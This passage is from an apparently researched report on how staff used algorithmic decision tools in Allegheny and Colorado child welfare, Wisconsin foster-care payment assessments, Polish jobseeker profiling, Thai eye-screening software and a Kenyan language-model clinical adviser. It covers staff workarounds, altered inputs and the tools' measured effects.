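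The belief about the number of people may also have come from accurate observation. The first version displayed the highest score of any child on the report. If the second did the same, adding a child who scored higher than the others could raise the displayed score, even though the model gives lower scores to larger groups of children.

A supervisor ran the tool several times on the same report and saw the score change, once from 14 to 7, with no apparent change in the data. This remained unexplained. The tool had already had a fault that affected its scores for more than two years, so a mistake by the supervisor is not the only plausible explanation.

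### Wrong scores that staff did not know about

Until February 2019, some database queries returned zero when they should have returned a count, so the model could receive a short history, or none, for a family with a long one. Most of the scores on screen were still correct or nearly correct, and the wrong ones were usually too low. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that call screeners were unaware of the problem, although they could still see the correct records in the databases.

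After discovering the fault, the county recalculated many of the scores. Researchers could then compare the displayed scores with the corrected ones to see whether staff had simply followed the number on the screen. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) was the first study to do this, and Fogliato and colleagues later extended it under the same title.

Cheng and Chouldechova found that staff did not go by the displayed score alone in 14,475 reports from December 2016 to July 2018. Some reports displayed a score that was too low, such as an 8 that should have been a 14. After adjusting for the allegations, the family's characteristics, the month and the supervisor, they found that staff were about 12 percentage points more likely to screen in these reports for investigation than reports that correctly displayed the same score. When the displayed score was too high, staff were about as likely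 to screen the report in as a correctly scored one, or slightly less likely.

Fogliato and colleagues also found that when staff screened in a report whose score was too low, the investigation was more likely to lead to services for the family or a reopened case than investigations of comparable reports with correct scores. These investigations therefore seem to have been justified.

The fault did not affect families at random, however. Families whose scores were too low may have been at greater risk in ways that even the corrected score does not capture, and staff could have been responding to that risk without suspecting that the score was wrong. The data therefore show that staff did not follow the score blindly, but not that they noticed the errors.

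Kawakami and colleagues saw screeners check the score against the family's records and the caller's account, which helps to explain how staff managed this. But interviews alone would probably not have uncovered the fault, although a screener might have remembered a family whose score seemed far too low for its history.

Most staff told Kawakami and colleagues that the score played a fairly minor part in their decisions. Fogliato and colleagues compared 12,680 reports from before the tool was introduced with 10,946 from after, and calculated for both periods which reports should have been mandatory screen-ins. Staff screened in 65% of these reports before the tool and 77% after, while the share for all other reports fell from 61% to 49%. They found no such shift between 2015 and the first half of 2016, before the tool arrived. Its introduction therefore seems to have changed decisions more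 than staff thought.

Weak evidence supports the claim that staff sometimes gave in to mandatory screen-ins. The fault wrongly marked 41 reports as mandatory. Staff screened these in more often than similar reports without the label, and investigators found grounds for further action in them less often. With so few cases, the difference in screen-in rates could be due to chance.

One screener estimated that following the tool every time would require at least 50% more caseworkers. In Cheng and Chouldechova's data, the tool marked 1,494 reports as mandatory, and staff screened in 63% of them. Screening in the rest would have increased the total number of investigations by about 9%, far less than the estimate implies. This does not refute the estimate, because the screener may also have meant high scores below 18, and the fault kept many scores too low in those years.

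### Racial gaps with and without staff decisions

Some staff believed that the tool gave higher scores to families from disadvantaged racial groups, but were unsure why. Fogliato and colleagues calculated how often the county screened in reports involving Black children before and after the tool's introduction. They then worked out what would have happened if the tool had decided alone, by assuming that the county screened in the same number of reports but chose those with the highest scores.

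| Share of reports screened in | Reports with a Black child | Other reports | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 |
| Staff with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 |
| Tool alone (calculated) | 66% | 51% | 15 |

The gap with staff involved was smaller than it would have been under the tool alone, but no smaller than before the tool arrived.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) also concluded, in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, that staff reduced the disparity in the tool's scores. (The lead author is not the Cheng who worked with Chouldechova.) A blog post about the study by GroupLens, a research group at the University of Minnesota, describes a worker who read a family's criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs, and who considered a prison term from ten years ago irrelevant.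 According to the post, staff reduced the disparity whether or not they meant to.

Fogliato and colleagues' data are consistent with that. They found no sign that staff were more willing to follow the score for one racial group than for another. The smaller gap came from staff using information besides the score. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises Cheng and colleagues' work as showing that staff overrode "erroneous" decisions, but a smaller gap does not prove that the overridden scores were wrong.

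The county replied that the comparison with the tool alone, in the last row of the table, is hypothetical. This is true, because the tool has never made the decisions by itself. The comparison is still useful for judging a policy that would leave staff less discretion. Pressure on staff not to override the tool brings decisions closer to those it would make alone, and the calculation suggests that the racial gap would widen if staff never overrode it.

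Cheng and Chouldechova found that the fault could also make staff look biased. Among reports with the same displayed score, staff screened in those about Black children roughly 3.5 percentage points more often than those about white children. But white children's displayed scores were more likely to be too high. Once the researchers accounted for the fault, the difference almost disappeared. They caution that the score relies on historical records that may reflect racial bias, so their result does not rule out an effect of race in other ways.

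### Experienced and newer screeners

Cheng and Chouldechova also divided the hotline's 76 call screeners by experience. Eleven senior screeners had worked there before and after the county introduced the tool, 16 junior screeners had started afterwards, and the other 49 were mostly temporary staff.

Senior screeners screened in more reports than junior ones at every displayed score, and their decisions varied less with the score. Each extra point was associated with an increase of about 0.8 percentage points in the chance that a senior screener would screen a report in, and about 1.1 for a junior screener. Between scores of 1 and 20, the total increase is about 15 percentage points for senior staff and 21 for junior staff.

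The difference is modest, and the researchers do not know which group decided better. They also did not find that experience helped screeners compensate for the technical fault. Supervisors said they sometimes gave more complex cases to senior staff, which could explain part of the difference in how often the two groups screened reports in.

Anyone interviewing at this hotline should still talk to both groups. Senior screeners can compare the tool's scores with how they used to decide, and junior screeners can show how someone who has never done the job without the score uses it. Interviewers should consider temporary staff separately, because they made up nearly two thirds of the screeners but handled only a quarter of the reports. A random sample of names would therefore consist mostly of people with limited experience of the tool.

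Four of the nine screeners Kawakami and colleagues spoke to had done the job without the tool, four had not, and one was unsure. The researchers sensibly published these details only as totals, so that managers could not identify anyone. As a result, readers cannot tell whether, for example, the objections to long-term prediction came mainly from people who remembered working without the tool.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

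None of the Allegheny studies randomly assigned which families the tool was used for. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a trial that did this with a similar tool in one of the largest counties in Colorado. The Centre for Social Data Analytics, whose researchers also worked on the Allegheny tool, developed the Colorado tool. It also displays a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal within two years. Even a child with the top score of 20 has only a 48% chance of removal, and a child who scores 15 has a 14% chance.

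In this county, teams of about five social workers meet on weekday mornings to decide which reports to investigate. In a trial covering 4,681 children, which ran for 17 months from November 2020, the teams could see scores only for a randomly chosen set of households. Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records to see which children came to harm, so the result did not depend on the agency's own decisions.

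Children whose scores were available to the team had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries. An index of harm, which combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, fell by 0.05 standard deviations. The agency did not investigate more families overall or more families with high scores.

These results are encouraging but not conclusive. Chance could explain the fall in injuries (p = 0.068), and the result for the index only just passes the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.046). The researchers chose the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them into the index. They detected no change in repeat reports or removals, although the trial was too small to provide much evidence about removals.

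The trial suggests that a score can help staff even if it doesn't predict exactly what they are deciding. This tool also predicted removal, and it ignored the current allegation. Grimon and Mills think it saved the teams some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. The teams' written notes support this explanation. Before the trial, staff had also received training with examples of when not to follow the score, such as when a child scores high but the report does not describe abuse or neglect as the law defines them. In Allegheny, staff had a three-hour session before the tool's launch, but few of those Kawakami and colleagues interviewed could recall learning what went into the score.

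The result does not carry over directly to Allegheny, where an individual screener makes the recommendation and scores of 18 or more trigger the mandatory rule, because the Colorado decisions were made by teams with no such rule. When Grimon and Mills simulated one, they found that the teams' own decisions, made with the score in view, would probably have protected children better than the rule. They also found that the agency had investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the previous year. This partly supports the Allegheny screener who said that the tool kept flagging families the agency already knew.

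Interviews could help explain what the trial measured. The notes do not necessarily record why a team set a high score aside. In about a quarter of the cases where a score was available, the notes do not mention it, and the team may have ignored it or just not recorded it. Despite the average improvement, the tool may have served some families badly, such as parents who report each other during a custody dispute. An interviewer could ask the teams whether they had met such families and what they did about the score. Grimon and Mills's hospital data could then show how those children fared.

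## Foster-care scores and jobseeker profiles: staff who change the inputs

Call screeners in Allegheny County had little control over the data behind their score, but frontline staff in Wisconsin's foster-care system and in Polish job centres supplied much of the data themselves. Some learned which answers produced which result and chose their answers accordingly. This is a workaround, a departure from the prescribed use of a system to get the job done. It is hard to see in the statistics because the software processes altered and accurate answers the same way.

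### Eighty meetings, then 20 interviews

Devansh Saxena and Shion Guha studied a private non-profit agency that provides child welfare services under contract to the state of Wisconsin. During the two years of fieldwork for *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, Saxena attended 80 meetings where staff discussed individual cases. Twenty-five were planning meetings, held within 45 days of a case reaching the agency, and 55 were later reviews of how to get the child into a permanent home.

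Saxena took notes at each meeting and asked the team leader afterwards about anything unclear. He and Guha then used the notes to write questions for interviews with 20 staff who regularly attended. When someone had complained about a tool in a meeting, the interviewer could ask that person to say more.

This order helped because the staff all knew the assessments they filled in but did not think of them as containing an algorithm. The researchers learned more once they focused on what frustrated staff and on results that staff had not expected.

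*A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena and colleagues, 2021) had already reported on eight months of fieldwork and 55 meetings in the same child welfare system. Both papers describe 20 interviews, and the interviewees' jobs and years of experience match wherever both papers give them. The interviewees are probably the same people, so the two papers should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

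Only two of the 20 interviewees were case managers, the staff who work directly with families. Most case managers leave within two years, and the researchers wanted people with longer experience. Eight were supervisors. Much of the evidence about what caseworkers do therefore comes from people who supervise or advise them.

### How an assessment came to set foster parents' pay

The Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths assessment, or CANS, has 104 items on subjects such as trauma, school and behaviour. Its original purpose was to help the people around a child discuss what the child needs and plan care. Wisconsin later used the same ratings to recommend mental health services and a level of foster care, and to calculate part of the foster parents' pay.

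The calculation is simple. Wisconsin DCF's *Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS)*, a form from the state's Department of Children and Families, sets it out for children aged 5 to 21:

1. A caseworker rates each item from 0 to 3.
2. The software takes a selected set of items, ignores any rated 0 or 1, and adds up those rated 2 or 3.
3. It multiplies the total by a fixed sum of money to give a monthly supplement.

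Foster parents receive the supplement on top of a basic payment that depends on the child's age. Wisconsin DCF's *Wisconsin Uniform Foster Care Rates* limits the supplement to foster parents certified at level 2 or higher. According to Wisconsin DCF's *Foster Care Rate* (2021), a guide to the state's software, the points appear automatically on the page where staff record the payment. Staff repeat the assessment at least every six months, and each new assessment ends the old rate.

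Suppose a nine-year-old girl arrives in a foster home angry, anxious, sleeping badly and wary of adults. The 2026 basic payment for her age is $495 a month, according to Wisconsin DCF's *Understanding the Uniform Foster Care Rate* (2026). The ratings below and the rate of $20 a point are invented. The example also assumes that all four items count and that the software adds the ratings themselves.

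| Invented example | On arrival | Six months later, rated accurately | Six months later, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger control | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Anxiety | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Sleep | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Attachment | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Points that count | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Supplement | $200 | $80 | $160 |
| Total monthly payment | $695 | $575 | $655 |

After six months of therapy, the girl sleeps better and trusts her foster parents, so an accurate assessment would cut their pay by $120 a month. They still drive her to therapy every week and tell the caseworker they can't manage on less. The caseworker has no other suitable home for her and knows that another move could set her back. If the caseworker raises two ratings from 1 to 2, the foster parents keep $80 of the $120 and the girl probably stays where she is.

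The small change has a large effect because ratings of 1 do not count. Under the example's assumptions, moving an item from 1 to 2 adds two points, while moving it from 2 to 3 adds only one.

The girl's file now falsely states that she has trouble sleeping and forming attachments. The software may therefore recommend services she doesn't need, and anyone who reviews the placement will underestimate how much it has helped her.

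### Why caseworkers altered the ratings

Saxena and Guha found three reasons why staff changed the ratings. Staff wanted to keep placements stable, and they thought the usual payment was too low. Also, according to a supervisor, some foster parents demanded the same rate for their next child as for their previous one, whatever the next child's needs.

The way staff gathered information made this easier. A proper assessment involves talking to teachers and others who know the child, but 14 of the 20 interviewees told Saxena and colleagues that heavy caseloads left time to talk only to the foster parents. The main evidence for the ratings therefore came from the people whose pay depended on them. Two data specialists added that caseworkers' yearly appraisals took account of whether they submitted assessments on time, which would not show a manager whether the ratings were accurate.

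Staff also changed scores for other reasons. The assessment covers behaviour over the past 30 days, but one child became severely depressed every year around the holidays, and a foster parent had to stop work to provide care. "We edit scores in anticipation," a consultant explained. In other cases the software recommended a residential centre that had no vacancy, so staff changed the ratings to fit a foster or group home, presumably by lowering them. An analyst therefore could not correct the agency's data by assuming that every score was somewhat too high.

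The rules offer two honest alternatives to changing the inputs, but neither rewards foster parents for the improvement they have helped to bring about. Foster parents can ask for a new rate at any time and appeal if they disagree with it, but the new rate would still depend on the child's needs. Staff can also record an "exceptional" payment, but this is for a child whose needs go beyond what the supplement covers, so it hardly suits one who is getting better.

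Several interviewees most disliked that payments fell when a child's needs did. One supervisor called this "the complete opposite of what we want it to do". The complaint is partly about policy, since the state describes the supplement as covering the costs of a child's additional needs, and paying less when those needs fall is consistent with that purpose. The false records are a clearer example of unintended behaviour, because staff regularly used an assessment meant to describe a child's needs to record whatever would produce an acceptable payment.

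The agency's leaders had developed another assessment, which teams score together to track how a child and the child's carers are coping with trauma. They refused to combine its seven parts into a single index because they thought staff were more likely to manipulate an assessment tied to one number. Staff preferred this tool, but it also came with more training and regular team discussion, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing money from the scoring.

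### Three profiles for Poland's unemployed

Poland introduced its profiling system in 2014 to decide what help job centres could offer each unemployed person. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) uses the questionnaire, the ministry's staff handbook and internal documents to describe how the system worked.

The questionnaire had 24 questions. The software filled in eight, such as age, education and length of unemployment, from existing records. A job-centre counsellor interviewed the person and answered the other 16 by choosing from fixed lists. Each answer carried between 0 and 8 points, and more points meant that the person would be harder to employ. The software added up the points under two headings, "distance from the labour market" and "readiness" to enter it, applied fixed weights, and compared the result with set boundaries. It then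 recommended one of three profiles, and the counsellor made the final choice.

| Profile | Employment potential | What it opened | What it closed or required |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | Job placement, grants to start a business, and some other services if justified | Most services available to profile II, unless staff made an exception |
| II | Average | The widest range, including training, careers advice and subsidised jobs, if there was money | Stricter duties, with the possible loss of all entitlements for not cooperating |
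| III | Low | Special programmes and outsourced services, which hardly existed in practice | All regular programmes, though the person no longer had to look for work |

About a third of unemployed people were in profile III, and none of them could appeal. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska), staff at one job centre describe seeing people in profile III as rarely as twice a year and people in profile II as often as once a week.

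The law required the help offered to be appropriate to each person's needs. But the ministry had set the formula's boundaries so that 60% of people would fall into profile II and 20% into each of the others, and it later changed these targets to 70% and 15%. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, nobody had statistically analysed what the people in each group needed. This became known through documents, some of which the ministry released only after a court ordered it to. A counsellor could not have discovered it from individual interviews.

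HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, reported shares of 2%, 65% and 33%. Altered answers could have contributed to the gap between these shares and the target, as could differences between the real caseload and the pilot data the ministry used. The figures aren't enough to separate these two possible causes.

### Making people fit the list

Counsellors often had to choose an answer that did not fit. The question about what made it difficult for the person to take up work had 22 possible answers, but homelessness and a criminal record were not among them. Counsellors told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska how they dealt with homeless clients. One chose "too much competition" if she thought employers would object to the lack of an address, but "lack of job search skills and self-presentation" if the person was dirty. Another approach was to ask about health or motivation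 until the client mentioned something on the list. At one job centre, staff made sure homeless people ended up in profile III whatever their score.

Two counsellors could therefore record different obstacles for the same person without either intending to deceive anyone.

The ministry feared that clients would lie to get a better profile, so it advised counsellors to hide the list of answers from them. The form was harder to complete because clients did not know what was on it. Counsellors asked the questions as if they were open-ended and then matched each reply to the list. If a client said she would work abroad for good enough pay, the counsellor had to decide whether that counted as being ready to go abroad. One unemployed person had not realised that the conversation was a profiling interview and did not know which profile it had produced.

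These examples show clients confused by the questions. They do not show how often clients lied, as the ministry feared.

Counsellors also rephrased questions and skipped some whose answers they thought they knew. They had little time to do otherwise, since 69% of the interviews in 2015 took four minutes at most, which leaves no more than 15 seconds for each of the 16 questions. An experienced counsellor said of one ambiguous question that "we need to steer" the conversation. She was describing how she explained the question to people, but such explanations can also lead a client towards a particular answer.

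Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur go further and report that staff sometimes used the answers to influence the profile. Neither paper estimates how often staff did this, and it is hard to distinguish from well-meant guesswork.

### An override rate of 0.58%

Counsellors could also override the recommended profile openly, but rarely did. In a 2015 letter to job-centre directors, cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, the ministry reported that counsellors had changed 0.58% of profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur give a looser figure of "below 4 per cent", from later research. The two figures are compatible, though they may cover different periods or count changes differently.

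According to the same letter, 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. About half of the staff had therefore disagreed strongly enough to override the software at some point, which gives a manager reason to doubt that counsellors almost always agreed with it. Few can have overridden it often, because counsellors had an average of 234 unemployed people each in 2014, and a rate of 0.58% works out at only one or two changes per counsellor.

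To override the software's recommendation, a counsellor had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect, and the software displayed a reminder that it registered every change. Choosing a different answer during the interview required no justification, so a counsellor who expected the wrong profile could do that before the software made a recommendation.

Suppose that counsellors disagree with the software's likely result in 100 of 1,000 interviews. In 60 of these they choose answers that produce the profile they want, in 34 they let the result stand to save time, and in six they override it. The override rate is 0.6%, although they disagreed in 10% of interviews. The ministry's figure is consistent with this invented example, but also with a much lower rate of disagreement.

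Even where a counsellor sincerely agreed with the result, the agreement meant less than it would in Allegheny County, because the Polish software worked partly from the counsellor's own impressions of the client. A counsellor who decided that someone was unmotivated, and entered answers to match, would naturally find the low profile convincing. The override rate therefore does not show whether a recommendation was good or just reflected the counsellor's own opinion.

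### Why Poland withdrew the system

The government abandoned profiling after a court ruling, not because of what counsellors did with the answers. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal held that the rules on which personal data the system could use should have been in an act of parliament, not a ministerial regulation. This breached the right to data protection on procedural grounds. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that campaigners and a human rights watchdog had also criticised the system, and that the government decided to scrap it by December 2019.

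Moving the same rules into an act would have met the tribunal's procedural objection, but the form would still have had no suitable answer for homeless people. A court ruling against a system therefore doesn't reliably show which of the staff's complaints were correct.

### Watching first and asking afterwards

Staff may be reluctant to tell an interviewer about altered inputs for fear of getting themselves or a colleague into trouble. Half of Saxena and colleagues' interviewees said that new caseworkers learned from co-workers how to handle the conflicts over pay by manipulating the assessment without arousing suspicion. People who have learned to hide this have little reason to describe it to a stranger, so an interviewer has to settle questions of confidentiality before asking about it.

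Other staff have nothing to hide but no longer notice what they do. The Polish counsellor who steered conversations saw this as part of explaining the question, so she could honestly have told an interviewer that she did not alter the data.

Hospital records have the same problem. Nurses told Koppel and colleagues about recording drug doses late, which was a workaround for a busy ward. The finished record would have looked complete to someone checking only for missing entries. An observer who shadows nurses, as Koppel did, can see one give a drug at ten and enter it at three, then ask what happened in between, so the nurse can talk about the habit without first having to remember it or recognise it as one.

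The same approach would work for the foster-care assessment. An observer might see a caseworker rate a child's sleep as 1, take a call from the foster parents and change the rating to 2. The observer can ask about that call in an interview afterwards. The interview is necessary because the caseworker may have learned something new about the child's nights, which would make the change a correction, and observation alone would not reveal this.

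The observer also has to be in the right place. Saxena heard staff discuss foster parents' pay at 11 of the 15 planning meetings covered by the 2021 paper, but caseworkers and supervisors negotiated the payment with the foster parents elsewhere. His evidence that staff altered ratings comes largely from what people said about it in meetings and interviews. To see someone change a rating, he would have needed to sit beside a caseworker completing the assessment.

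In interviews, supervisors spoke bluntly about caseworkers raising scores. They may have come to trust Saxena, who had attended their meetings for months, or the practice may have been so common that nobody thought it worth hiding. They were also describing what their staff did, which is easier than confessing to something themselves. Neither paper compares these interviews with interviews by someone who had not observed the staff first, so it is unclear how much observing first mattered.

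### Misconduct or system behaviour?

A manager could object that this is a disciplinary problem and not the system's behaviour, because the foster-care software correctly adds up whatever ratings caseworkers enter, even if they are false.

In some cases the staff are at fault. Suppose a caseworker knows that a child needs little extra care, but exaggerates the child's problems because the foster parent demands the usual price. The caseworker is giving away public money on false grounds, even though the form allowed an accurate answer. If one team does this and others with similar cases do not, the explanation lies with that team.

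The homeless jobseeker's case is different because the Polish form had no accurate answer to choose, and the counsellor could not leave the question blank because the software required every answer before assigning a profile. Even the most honest counsellor would have recorded something misleading. Disciplining staff could not have fixed this, because the problem was in the questionnaire.

The caseworker who raises a girl's ratings to save her placement is harder to classify. The caseworker knowingly makes a false entry. But the state used the same ratings to describe the child and to set the foster parents' payment, which falls as the child recovers. Any caseworker who wants to keep a good placement faces the same pressure every six months. When many staff respond to it in the same way, that is unintended behaviour of the system as people use it, even if each false entry also breaks a rule.

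Saxena and Guha use two terms for what the caseworkers did. "Gamification" means the skill of manipulating the ratings, and "repair work" means the extra labour of making a badly fitting system serve families. They prefer "repair work" because caseworkers mostly meant to help. That term seems fair for the consultant who planned for a child's yearly depression, but too generous where the money went to foster parents who exaggerated. Even well-meant changes can leave the record inaccurate for the next person who relies on it.

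An investigator can tell the two apart by asking whether the pattern would persist if all staff followed the instructions exactly. In the Polish example it would, so the questionnaire needs changing. In the foster-care example the false ratings would disappear, but some placements might break down when the payments fell. An agency that enforced accurate scoring without changing how it paid foster parents could therefore lose some of its better foster homes.

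## Eye screening in Thailand and a language-model adviser in Kenya

Nurses in Thai clinics used Google software that checks photographs for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes if doctors don't catch it early. The nurses sometimes retook or edited a photograph to get the software to give a result, unlike the Wisconsin caseworkers and Polish counsellors, who changed what they entered to get a different result.

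Thailand aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy each year, but it had about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million patients. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), Google's software could identify the disease with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, give a result in under 10 minutes. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared the software with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, all of them "gradable", meaning clear enough to judge.

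For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020), a team from Google observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that were trying out the software. The paper was one of the first published studies of how a deep-learning system works in patient care. According to the lead researcher's blog post, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020), the team visited the clinics regularly over eight months, while a separate study measured the software's accuracy.

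### One patient, from photograph to result

Before the software arrived, nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the normal-looking images to a specialist in batches covering several weeks. Replies usually took another week or two. If an image looked abnormal, some nurses sent it by instant message and heard back within days, occasionally hours.

With the software, a visit went roughly like this:

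1. The patient waits, in some cases from six in the morning.
2. The nurse photographs the retina with a special camera, often in poor lighting.
3. The clinic uploads the image over the internet.
4. The software checks whether the image is clear enough to read.
5. If it is, the software looks for signs such as leaking blood vessels and gives a result while the patient is still there.
6. If it isn't, the software gives no result, and the nurse tells the patient to see a specialist at another clinic on another day.

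MIT Technology Review reports that the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to refuse poor ones, because a blur or dark patch can hide a part of the eye needed for the diagnosis. Small pupils are a common cause of poor images. In another screening study, *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*, 31.0% of patients had at least one unreadable eye, falling to 11.4% after staff dilated their pupils.

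A patient whose picture was rejected could lose a day's work and have to make a long journey. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they thought the eye looked healthy, and some spent time retaking or editing the picture. Slow internet connections added to the delay. One nurse said that her clinic had screened only 10 patients in the first two hours.

The software's log could have shown how many images it rejected, but not the lighting in the room or why the nurse tried again. The reported share is of images, not patients. A patient has two eyes and a nurse may photograph either eye more than once, so the share of patients sent elsewhere could have been higher or lower than a fifth.

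### Why a test on usable images could not show this

An accuracy test on gradable images leaves out every image the software would reject. Suppose the software correctly grades 95% of the images it accepts, and each of 1,000 patients has one image taken.

| Invented example | Test with only usable images | Clinic where 20% are rejected | Clinic where 40% are rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images the software reads | 1,000 | 800 | 600 |
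| Correct results | 950 | 760 | 570 |
| Accuracy on the images it reads | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Patients who leave with a correct result | 95% | 76% | 57% |

The accuracy figure is the same in all three columns, even though many more patients leave the second clinic without an answer. Testing the software on another 25,000 usable images would make the 95% estimate more precise but would not reveal this problem.

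A test can include the unusable images and report their share. *Validation of an Automated Screening System for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a study of a different product, did this and reported a share of 11.6%. The share depends on the camera, the room, the patients and how strict the quality check is, so a clinic can't assume that another site's figure applies to its own patients.

In *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland*, people with ungradable images had an average age of 72 and were older than those whose screening succeeded. An accuracy figure based only on usable images is therefore least informative about some of the oldest patients.

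### Were the nurses right about the rejected images?

Nurses believed that some of the rejected images showed healthy eyes, which would make the follow-up appointments unnecessary. Most told Beede and colleagues that they felt comfortable judging whether the disease was present, but their skill varied, and they generally could not tell how severe it was.

The Scottish study, which followed up 3,567 people whose first images were ungradable, gives an idea of how often such a belief might be correct. At their next screening, 62% had no retinopathy, 10% had some, and 28% had ungradable images again. About one in seven of those with a readable second result had the disease, although some may have developed it in the meantime. A nurse who assumed that every rejected eye was healthy would usually have been right, but could have missed patients who needed care.

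Whether an image is readable is a matter of judgement. In a Kenyan study, *The diagnostic accuracy of diabetes retinopathy screening*, one grader called 105 images ungradable, but another thought 46 of them were readable and saw no disease in 34 of those. The second grader may have been overconfident, or the first too cautious.

The nurses were therefore probably right about many patients, but it was not safe to dismiss rejections on that basis. Beede says Google's team changed the study's procedure so that an eye specialist reviewed each ungradable image alongside the patient's medical records, where previously the patient was referred automatically. This was a sensible response that did not depend on the nurses being right.

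The software was designed to refuse poor images, so the refusals were intended. Sending people with healthy eyes on unnecessary journeys is a better candidate for unintended behaviour, because the purpose was to screen more people quickly with few specialists.

### Later results for the Google system

The system performed well in a larger field study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022). Nine Thai sites used it to screen 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. Its accuracy for sight-threatening disease was 94.7%. It detected 91.4% of these cases, compared with 84.8% for the Thai specialists who checked the same images, and was about as good as they were at clearing healthy patients.

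The study's results don't contradict what the nurses said about rejected images. It reports that 31.5% of patients were referred to a specialist, but that figure counts patients with signs of disease, poor eyesight or ungradable images together. The study also excluded people whose eyes staff could not photograph at all.

In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, an independent commentary on the study, Yuan and Lee (2022) accept that the software reads images well. They point out that other benefits, such as better attendance at follow-up appointments, remained unproven, and that nobody had a validated solution to the slow connections and camera problems. HealthExec quotes a Wall Street Journal report of similar problems at an Indian hospital, where images from field clinics were often too poor for the tool to give a diagnosis. Google nevertheless expanded the tool's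 use, and Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* says that over 200,000 patients have been screened worldwide.

### Red, yellow and green in Nairobi

Penda Health, a company that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a language model to check clinicians' decisions during a visit. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship but are not doctors. The tool is called AI Consult. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how its second version works:

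1. The clinician fills in part of the patient's electronic record, such as the diagnosis, and moves to another field.
2. The software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, along with Kenyan guidelines and examples of good and bad practice.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.
4. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can choose to open. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.
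5. The clinician decides what to do. If the clinician changes the record, the model checks it again.

In early 2025, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at 15 clinics access to the tool. The study compared 57 clinicians who had it with 49 who did not, over about 39,600 visits. (The paper gives a total of 39,849, but its two groups add up to 39,579.) A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. The results below cover the main study period, from March to mid-April.

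| Type of error | Reduction with the tool | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

These are relative reductions. In absolute terms, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14.

But the raters saw only the written record. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement, particularly in history-taking, may reflect better notes rather than better care. The raters also agreed with one another only a little more often than they would have by chance. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients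 answered the follow-up call.

### Ignored, or never seen in time?

Penda's managers tracked how often clinicians acted on the alerts using a "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's final response on any part of the visit was red. For clinicians without the tool, the software ran in "shadow mode", recording the alerts it would have given without displaying them, which gave the managers a baseline for the rate.

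At first, clinicians who could see the alerts left 35–40% of visits in red, about the same share as those who could not. Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally sound, so clinicians appeared to be ignoring good advice.

When Penda staff shadowed clinicians at every clinic, they found another explanation. The system was often too slow for the advice to arrive in time for the clinician's decision. Testing before the launch had missed this because the delay grew as the software made more requests at once. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.

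Penda also learned from talking to clinicians that some wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, so an alert about the prescription came too late, however quickly the software responded. The managers coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit, which was a major change for some.

By the end of the study, the rate had fallen to about 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. Penda had fixed the software, coached staff and encouraged them to use the tool, all within the same few weeks, so it is not possible to tell from the fall how much each contributed.

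After an infant died early in the trial, Penda could not establish whether the clinician had seen the model's alerts. The infant had arrived with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and the log recorded that the model had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. But red alerts did not yet appear reliably, and the software was not recording whether clinicians acknowledged them.

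### Red alerts that clinicians disputed

Some clinicians saw alerts that they thought were wrong. In an anonymous survey at the end of the trial, all 36 respondents who had the tool said it improved the quality of their care, but several also described faults. One said it flagged injections as a problem even when, according to the notes, the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Another said it flagged a single immediate dose as incomplete treatment.

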